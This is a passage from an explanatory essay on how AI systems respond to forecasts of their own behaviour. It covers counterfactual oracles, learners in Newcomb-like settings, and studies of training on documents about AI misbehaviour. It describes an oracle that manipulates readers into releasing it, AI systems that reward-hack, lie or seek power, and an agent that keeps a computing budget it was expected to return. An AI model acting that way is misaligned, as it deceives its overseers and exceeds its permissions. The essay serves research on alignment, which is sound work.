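If an announcement counts as self-consistent when it names the more common response, only "You will carry out this request" is self-consistent. Announcing "You will refuse this request" makes refusal four and a half times as common as it was without an announcement, but refusal is still the less common response.

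The 90% figure is right for a forecast that the model never sees. It is 6 percentage points too low for a model that has read that it will comply, and 35 points too high for one that has read that it will refuse. The forecaster can't assume that the figure would still be right if she announced "There is a 90% chance that you will carry out this request", because that sentence is a new input that she hasn't tested.

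She also needs enough runs. With 100 runs per row, the standard error of the 90% figure is 3 points, and the gap between 90% and 96% could easily be luck. With 1,000 runs per row, the gap is more than five times its standard error.

### What the table leaves out

The table covers three inputs, but there are far too many possible announcements to test them all. Twenty words, each chosen from a vocabulary of 1,000, can make 10⁶⁰ strings. Most are nonsense, but "You will refuse", "We expect a refusal" and "Models like you usually refuse this" all make sense, and they may not have the same effect. The forecaster can instead commit to a short list of sentences and test each one.

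A language model normally picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so the table gives rates, not the outcome of a particular run. A forecaster who also knows the random numbers in advance can do better, provided she can reproduce each run exactly. The model is a contrarian in a given run if it would defy either announcement, whichever she made. In the example, at most 4% of runs are contrarian, because the model defies "You will carry out this request" only that often. In every other run at least one announcement would come true, so she could announce correctly at least 96% of the time, and always if no run is contrarian.

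The model may also behave differently in use than it did in the test. A developer may update it, the request may come at the end of a long conversation instead of at the start, or the model might treat an obvious test differently from real use. If so, the forecaster's table accurately describes the model she tested but not the one reading her announcement.

Finally, a forecaster who keeps correcting her prediction may never reach one that holds. Suppose another model complies in 30% of runs when told that it will comply, and in 80% when told that it will refuse. If she always announces the response she saw most often in the last round, she will alternate between the two predictions forever. She might still find a compliance rate that proves accurate when she announces it.

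### Hide it, publish it, or score it unread

The forecaster can use the 90% figure if she keeps her forecast hidden, but she has to hide its consequences too. If the operators take away a tool whenever they expect the model to misuse it, the model can infer the forecast from the missing tool, just as an agent in transparent Newcomb infers the prediction from the contents of the glass box.

A forecaster who publishes the whole conditional table doesn't have to choose one announcement. This works well if only the operators read the table. If the model reads it, the table is another untested announcement, and the model may react to it as a contrarian reacts to a note about full boxes. The forecaster would then have to put the table in the input, measure all the rates again, and look for a table that stays correct after the model has read it.

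She can also publish a forecast only if it is self-consistent, meaning that it usually comes true after the system reads it. In the example, the only such forecast is "You will carry out this request", and publishing it raises compliance from 90% to 96%. If the request is harmful, publishing the forecast makes the harm more likely.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses this danger for oracles, AI systems that can act only by answering questions. An oracle could influence the world through its answers, and a capable one might word an answer to manipulate its readers into releasing it. One remedy is to let the oracle choose only from a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe, which would also make it practical to test every announcement. The paper advises against questions where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely, and recommends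 questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same as if the oracle had stayed silent. The invented request passes this test, since compliance is the more common response either way. But the test ensures only that the best answer stays the same, and the rate still moves by six points.

Their other remedy is the *counterfactual oracle*, which is scored only when nobody reads its answer. It works like this. With some small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits to see what happens, compares it with the hidden answer, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. The oracle's reward is therefore

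R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. An answer that people read earns nothing whatever it leads them to do, so the oracle has no reason to manipulate them. It does best by reporting the value of F to be expected if nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If investors and customers saw it, a company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. As training went on, the network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones.

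For example, if a company would make 6 when nobody sees a forecast, the oracle learns to say 6. Once people read that forecast, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been self-consistent, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the oracle isn't rewarded for finding it. A counterfactual oracle would likewise answer 90% for the invented request. The operators would learn from this how the model behaves when it doesn't see a prediction, which may be what they want to know, but they shouldn't expect the figure to hold once the model has read it.

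The design has drawbacks. The oracle learns only when its answer is erased, so if the operators erase one answer in 100, they need about 50,000 questions to produce 500 training examples. A machine must also be able to score the answers. "Will this treatment work?" is useful for training only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is erased. And the operators can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might predict this and forecast what will happen after people read the second one's answer.

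Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the reward isn't essential, since a system that only predicts how a sequence continues can be counterfactual in the same way. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* is more cautious about the approach, because the safety of such an oracle depends on which counterfactual the designers choose, how the trained model represents it internally, and how several oracles interact. Some counterfactuals would be safer than the ones people know how to implement.

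### Learning from an environment that knows your policy

So far the program has been fixed, but a program may also be learning in an environment that responds to its policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car that chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same on both, and careful driving looks best. Then the manufacturer sells thousands of careful cars. Drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off, which makes journeys longer and cancels some of the gain in safety. The experiment measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but not the effect of other drivers knowing that the car has a careful policy.

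Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners. Such a learner estimates how much reward follows each act in each situation, and it increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the box is opaque and the predictor forecasts one-boxing with the learner's own probability x of doing it. The expected rewards are

one-boxing: 10x
two-boxing: 10x + 5.

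Two-boxing is better by 5 for any x. But the learner's average reward over both acts is

x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,

which rises from 5 for a committed two-boxer to 10 for a committed one-boxer. The learner compares acts, so it drifts towards two-boxing and ends up with half of what it could have had.

Bell and colleagues consider a learner whose estimates become accurate for whatever policy it settles on, and which eventually almost always takes the act with the highest estimate. They prove that it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one that uses only acts that are best when that policy is predicted. Fleeing to Aleppo fails a similar test, self-ratification. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time.

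The theorem covers every situation that the learner keeps meeting, so it applies to a glass box that the learner keeps finding full. If the learner also keeps trying both acts, it will discover that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, and it can't settle on leaving the $1,000 behind. Its estimates of what each act pays would be accurate, but whether the box contains the million depends on its policy.

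A learner that stops experimenting early may never find out that two-boxing pays more, and so may stick with one-boxing. This is luck, though, since it could just as easily get stuck on two-boxing.

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions between situations vary continuously with the learner's policy. They think this continuity is realistic because even an environment that has the learner's source code may only be able to estimate the learner's action probabilities by running the program repeatedly, and small changes in policy then have small effects.

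A learner may still fail to reach the ratifiable policy. In Death in Damascus with an unpredictable coin, the only ratifiable policy is to toss the coin. One common kind of learner nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value and occasionally tries the others. It never splits its choices evenly, as a coin toss would, so it can't converge to any policy if it keeps experimenting.

Another kind of learner, called softmax, gives acts with similar estimates similar probabilities and becomes more decisive over time. In a variant where going to Aleppo earns a reward of 5 instead of 0 when Death goes there, the best policy is to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. In simulations, softmax learners found it reliably if they became decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-act problem in which such learners almost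 certainly never settle. The only ratifiable policy there is to choose each act with equal probability, and a softmax learner that comes close to this policy gets pushed away again.

Bell and colleagues suspect the same of a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each act with the same probability as the learner. A win is worth 1 and a loss is worth -10. In experiments the learners kept switching between acts, and in some runs each phase lasted longer than the one before. They couldn't prove that this goes on for ever.

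These results concern learners that assign values to acts. Bell and colleagues note that, in earlier work, learners that assign values directly to policies instead converge on the policy with the highest expected reward among those they consider. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner would compare an expected reward of 10 for always one-boxing with 5 for always two-boxing. Bell and colleagues leave open how their results extend to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy itself, so the theorem doesn't predict what every trained AI system will do.

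### Planning for the worst forecast

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, the agent instead works with an incomplete description of an environment that predicts it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy explains that an agent can't fully model an environment that contains a predictor of the agent, because this would lead to the same sort of paradox as telling someone what she will do.

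An ordinary probabilistic hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that might happen. In its simplest form, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such assignments. For instance, it might specify that every second digit in a sequence is zero and leave the other digits open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case among the assignments in the set.

The hypothesis for Newcomb's problem includes one world for each policy that the predictor might have forecast. Some of these forecasts are wrong. *Belief functions and decision theory* excludes them with an imaginary infinite reward, called Nirvana, which the agent receives if it ever acts against the forecast. A world that leads to Nirvana can't be the worst case, so the agent can ignore it. When the box is opaque, the agent's act always contradicts a wrong forecast, so only correct ones remain. The worst case is then $1,000,000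 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes.

Newcomb's problem is harder when the box is transparent. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* analyzes three versions. Under the empty-box rule, the theory recommends the contrarian policy, which is the best one. Under the full-box rule with a perfect predictor, the theory fails. The next table gives the winnings for each combination of policy and forecast, and marks a combination "excluded" if the agent's act would contradict the forecast.

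| Agent's policy | Forecast: always one-box | Forecast: conformist | Forecast: always two-box | Forecast: contrarian | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Excluded | $0 | $0 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Excluded | $1,000 |
| Always two-box | Excluded | Excluded | $1,000 | Excluded | $1,000 |
| Contrarian | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | $0 | $0 |

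The problem arises in the conformist's row, when the predictor wrongly takes her for a committed two-boxer and leaves the box empty. She sees the empty box and takes both, as the forecast says she would. The forecast is wrong only about what she would do if she saw a full box, and because of the forecast she never sees one. Her worst case is therefore $1,000, the same as a committed two-boxer's, and the theory gives her no reason to prefer one-boxing on a full box.

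The condition of *pseudocausality* rules out such cases. A problem satisfies it if it has an optimal policy such that any other policy is also optimal if an agent following it would never actually make a different choice from the one the first policy prescribes. The full-box rule with a perfect predictor violates this condition. A committed two-boxer always sees an empty box and takes both, as someone following the optimal policy would on seeing an empty box, yet the two-boxer ends up with $999,000 less. Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect driver fails for the same reason. A man who would refuse to pay is left in the desert, where he acts as a man who would pay would act if left there.

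If the game repeats, occasional mistakes by the predictor can solve the problem. Suppose it fills the box 1% of the time even when it expects the agent to two-box on seeing the million. In a single round, the conformist and the committed two-boxer still have the same worst case. But over many rounds, a conformist whom the predictor keeps mistaking for a two-boxer will eventually see a full box, one-box, and contradict the forecast. The chance that the wrong forecast has not been contradicted is 37% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. With enough rounds, the conformist's worst case approaches $1,000,000 per round, while the committed two-boxer's stays at $11,000. The theory then recommends one-boxing on a full box.

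*Belief functions and decision theory* also describes a repair that makes the agent's behaviour noisy. A coin occasionally makes her do the opposite of what she intended, and the predictor, which knows about the coin, then reverses its decision about whether to fill the box. Every intention is therefore tested from time to time, so any wrong forecast is eventually exposed.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* states a general theorem for repeated problems. If a problem is pseudocausal, a policy that is best by infra-Bayesianism's worst-case standard also becomes best for the problem itself as the weight the agent gives to distant rounds approaches the weight it gives to the present one. In the paper's examples, the theory approximates FDT, and it has the advantage that a program can carry out its calculations.

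*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) describes such a program, but tests it only on the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, where pseudocausality holds. The program had nothing to learn, because the experimenters gave it the full reward table and the predictor's accuracy. It calculated the expected reward for each one-boxing rate on a list and picked the best. This shows that an agent that evaluates policies can avoid the two-boxing that Bell and colleagues' learners drift into, at least when someone tells it how the predictor works.

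The infra-Bayesian program did learn in a separate experiment with two slot machines. In risky worlds, the machine that paid out more often could also make the player lose 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian program that initially assigned a 99% probability to its world being safe had a median loss of about 610 compared with the best possible play, while the infra-Bayesian program lost about 10. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian program lost about 40 because it planned for the worst, while a Bayesian program with accurate initial beliefs lost only 0.4. The agent doesn't see a forecast before it chooses in either experiment.

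## What do language models do when told how they will behave?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows a language model a forecast of its own answer and counts how often its answer then matches the forecast. Researchers have instead planted suggestions in prompts, trained models on documents about how AI systems behave, asked models about Newcomb's problem, and asked them to predict their own behavior.

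### Hints and expectations in the prompt

A planted hint is fairly similar to a forecast. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question with a remark that suggests one of the answers, then asks it again without the remark. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that if the answer changes, the remark mattered. Forecasters could test the effect of announcing a forecast in the same way. But a hint suggests which answer is right, so a model that finds the question hard has good reason to follow it. That difficulty gives the model no reason to follow a forecast, which is about the answer it will give.

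According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces, the text a model writes out as it reasons before answering. So an experimenter probably couldn't tell from a trace whether a forecast had influenced the model, and would have to compare its answers with and without the forecast.

A prompt can also imply an expectation without stating it. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), the description of a tool implied that using it would bring relief. Models then changed their reports of how unpleasant the task was, although the state of the task had not changed. The paper treats this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user seems to believe. The models seem to have conformed to an implied forecast, but only in how they described themselves. A model that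 adjusts its self-description to please a user might still take the $1,000 that someone predicted it would leave.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that models become more likely to mention something after being told not to. Some parts of the network suppress the forbidden word while others amplify it. Naming the word may be enough to make it more likely, so the result needn't be a sign of defiance. If forecasts work the same way, "you will mention bears" and "you will not mention bears" would both make the model more likely to mention bears. It would then seem to conform to the first forecast and defy the second. An experimenter would need to test both forecasts, along with a prompt that names the act without predicting anything.

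### Forecasts in the training data

During pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict huge amounts of text. Some of this text describes AI systems that lie, seize power or resist being shut down. According to the hypothesis of *self-fulfilling misalignment*, a model trained on such text tends to behave like the systems it describes.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. The first model learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same text with most of the material about AI removed. The third learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly. The fourth learned from the same mix, except that the AI systems in its synthetic documents behaved well.

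They then gave each model 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers intend. In one example, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the system's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

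| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate by 36 percentage points on the covered questions and by 34 on the others. The documents about badly behaved AI raised it by only 6 points on the covered questions and had no effect on the others. Both models got about the same amount of extra text about AI in difficult situations, so the amount can't explain the difference between them.

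These documents are forecasts only in a loose sense. They are stories, news articles, lectures and research papers about other AI systems, and they explain why each system acted as it did. With about 2,800 documents of each kind for every covered question, a model could simply have learned the answers. The 1,503 uncovered questions make it less likely that this explains the whole effect, although they have the same format and deal with similar risks.

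The effect of the good documents also persisted after further training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models to act as assistants, on the same data. With a prompt that asked for good conduct, the model that had learned from the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model that had learned from the bad documents ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct bad behaviour more easily if earlier training included a lot of it. But they trained only one model of each kind, and all were far smaller than the leading commercial models.

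OpenAI tried the same documents on a more capable model and found a much smaller effect. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One version learned from 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, one from the same number about badly behaved AI, and one from neither. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

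On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On most conversation tests, the versions given documents about good and bad behaviour scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the version given no extra documents. On tests where the model carried out tasks, the three averages didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make AI misbehaviour a more prominent topic for the model, which could help it learn good conduct later. If so, the documents' topic mattered more than whether they described good or bad behaviour.

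The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, has a stake in this question because critics say its stories might cause the behaviour it warns about. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that training after pretraining has much more influence on a model's values, and that one more story hardly matters among all the text ever written. It adds that if the effect is real, developers can use it to make models behave well.

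The AI Futures Project considers a 2025 experiment by Hu at Anthropic the clearest example of the effect. Researchers trained the company's model Claude on fake documents in which Claude either constantly "reward-hacks", which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, or never does. The model trained on the reports of cheating cheated more. The tendency fell sharply after every kind of later training that dealt with the model's behaviour, but some of it remained after training that taught only the format of an answer. Of the training experiments, this one is the closest to a visible prediction, because the documents were about the model being trained on them.

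The AI Futures Project is probably right that later training usually overrides earlier training when it deals directly with the behaviour in question. But Tice and colleagues found a gap of 25 points even after identical later training, so it doesn't always erase the effects of earlier training. Their safety data was mostly about misuse by people, while their questions were about deception and power-seeking, which may be why so much of the gap remained.

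### When either forecast comes true

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much contrary training it takes to undo the effect of such documents. Their models had to choose ships for trading runs. Each model first learned from documents describing dispatchers that follow a charter of rules, or from documents describing dispatchers that maximise profit. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the right ship under the charter was also the most profitable one. The researchers then tested it on cases where these were different ships.

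In their largest model, which has about 110 billion parameters, the version trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the version trained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. After they replaced 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, those rates fell to 13% and 46%.

Before that change, the model behaved much like a conformist. Either set of documents would have been about 90% accurate in predicting how the model would behave after training on it. Nobody could have picked the correct forecast by studying the model before training, because the choice of documents determined which one came true.

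Tice and colleagues' models reliably behaved as their training documents described only when the documents described good behaviour. For models trained on documents about well-behaved AI, a forecast of good behaviour would have been right on 91% of the questions the documents covered and 94% of the others. For models trained on documents about badly behaved AI, a forecast of bad behaviour would have been right on 51% of the covered questions and 40% of the others.

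A bare forecast also lacks the examples that produced much of the effect Baines and colleagues found. The charter had seven rules, and in another experiment the final examples demonstrated only five of them. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time after learning from the charter documents, compared with 19% after unrelated documents. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two rules with general descriptions of models that follow them. A forecast like "This model follows the charter" is also a general description.

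Training can also give a model a low opinion of itself that then comes partly true. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, in the role of an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. Models that learned to believe they were incapable later answered "I don't know" more often than models that learned the opposite belief, by between 6.8 and 15.8 percentage points, although they didn't know less. In Gemma, training on unrelated negative beliefs also raised the rate by 6 or 7 points, so only part of its 11.9-point rise came from the belief about ability. Someone who predicted that an "incapable" model would fail to answer would be right more often after this training.

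### Questions about the boxes

Asking a model what it would do in Newcomb's problem takes far fewer resources than training one. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. They found that more capable models, and models that understood decision theory better, were more likely to favour one-boxing.

The dataset is now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and another 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing. A model that guessed at random would get 40% of the 407 right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right.

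One of the questions, which *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reproduces in part, is whether Alice, who is about to play the transparent version of the game, should buy and wear a sleep mask. This is the blindfold that an agent following EDT would pay for and an agent following CDT would have no use for. A model can work out what each theory recommends here without following either, so a high score shows that it understands the theories but not what it would do itself.

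When asked what to choose, models mostly favour taking one box. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported this for the leading models of 2025. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, put 64 problems to 15 models and collected 5,760 responses. On average, 84% of the models' choices supported EDT. The models answered 93.8% of the questions about EDT correctly, but only 48.7% of those about CDT, so some of their apparent preference for EDT may come from not understanding CDT.

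These figures count how many models one-box when the box is opaque. EDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing in that case but disagree when the box is transparent, so we can't infer from the figures which theory the models follow or what they would do if they could see the prediction.

A model's explanation of its choice may not settle this either, since *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its real ones. The paper also mentions pilot results in which models were less inclined to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin than to one-box, although the two problems have a similar structure. A model that had only learned the popular answer to Newcomb's problem might show the same pattern.

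Even consistent answers would be weak evidence of how a model behaves in a real case, because nobody has predicted its choice and it gives up nothing by answering. The story about boxes also makes it obvious that the question is about philosophy. In a real case, a company might give an AI agent a large computing budget only because it expects the agent to hand back whatever it doesn't need. Once the agent has the budget, it could find a use for all of it. It then faces the hitchhiker's choice, but its instructions don't mention a desert or a predictor.

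Baines and colleagues' dispatchers show that what a model says can differ greatly from what it does. After the 164 contrary examples, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter much less often, but it still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before. In a separate experiment, a model that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the more profitable ship.

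### Models that predict themselves

A model's answer about what it would do in front of the boxes is a forecast of its own behaviour. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted itself better than other models trained on the same facts about it. Binder and colleagues concluded that a model has privileged access to itself, meaning information that an outside observer of its behaviour doesn't have.

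Critics soon offered other explanations. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that Binder and colleagues' models needed special training before they showed the ability clearly, and that differences between the models could account for the result. Later work found that the more similar two models are, the better they predict each other. A model is most similar to itself, and its advantage in predicting itself was no larger than this similarity would suggest. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but does not take this to show that they observe their own processing.

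Recent results suggest that language models predict their own behaviour poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models behaved in nine evaluations, such as whether they gave in to pushback or lied under pressure, with the models' predictions of how often they would do so. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do on the same items gave 0.28. So the models mostly seemed to be describing a typical AI assistant, and describing it too favourably. The largest models showed no detectable advantage in predicting themselves in particular.

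The effects of small changes to a prompt are also hard for a model to predict. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a model a request that it normally carries out and asks which of three added instructions is most likely to make it refuse. In one example, the model picked an instruction to assume the worst about the request and refuse if any misuse was possible. That instruction produced no refusals in five trials, while an instruction to answer in a rigid data format produced one.

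Training can improve this skill. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* reports gains in three open-weight models, and *Would this change your answer?* reports substantial gains in two models. But according to the second paper, nobody has yet shown that training a model to explain what caused its behaviour carries over to a completely new kind of task. Showing a model a forecast changes its prompt, and a model trained on other prompt changes may not foresee the forecast's effect.

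A language model that writes down a prediction of its own behaviour can act as its own visible predictor. Language models write one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. If a model writes "I will refuse" before it decides, that forecast is in its input when it decides. A model that tends to do what it is predicted to do would then fulfil its own forecasts even if it had no self-knowledge. Tests of self-knowledge therefore have to keep the forecast out of the model's input when it acts.

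*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a task that could easily be adapted into the missing experiment. One prompt presents an ethical dilemma and asks the model how likely it is to choose each of two actions after reasoning step by step. Another prompt has the model do that reasoning and choose. An experimenter could add the model's real forecast to the second prompt in some runs and the opposite forecast in others, then compare the choices with those made without a forecast. If the model tended to choose whichever action the forecast named, even when the forecast was the opposite of its own, that would be evidence of conformity.

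A forecast can affect a model that has trained on it, even if it isn't in the prompt. *Strangers to Themselves* found that training a model on records of its own behaviour could teach it to make narrow predictions about itself, but also changed the behaviour it was predicting. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. When the researchers trained the original GPT-4.1 on that version's descriptions of itself, the original became misaligned too, at slightly higher rates, mainly in tests where it had to act. Training on the original model's self-descriptions had no similar effect. The meaning of the descriptions may not have caused the misalignment, though, because text written by one model can pass on traits to another even when it doesn't mention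 them.
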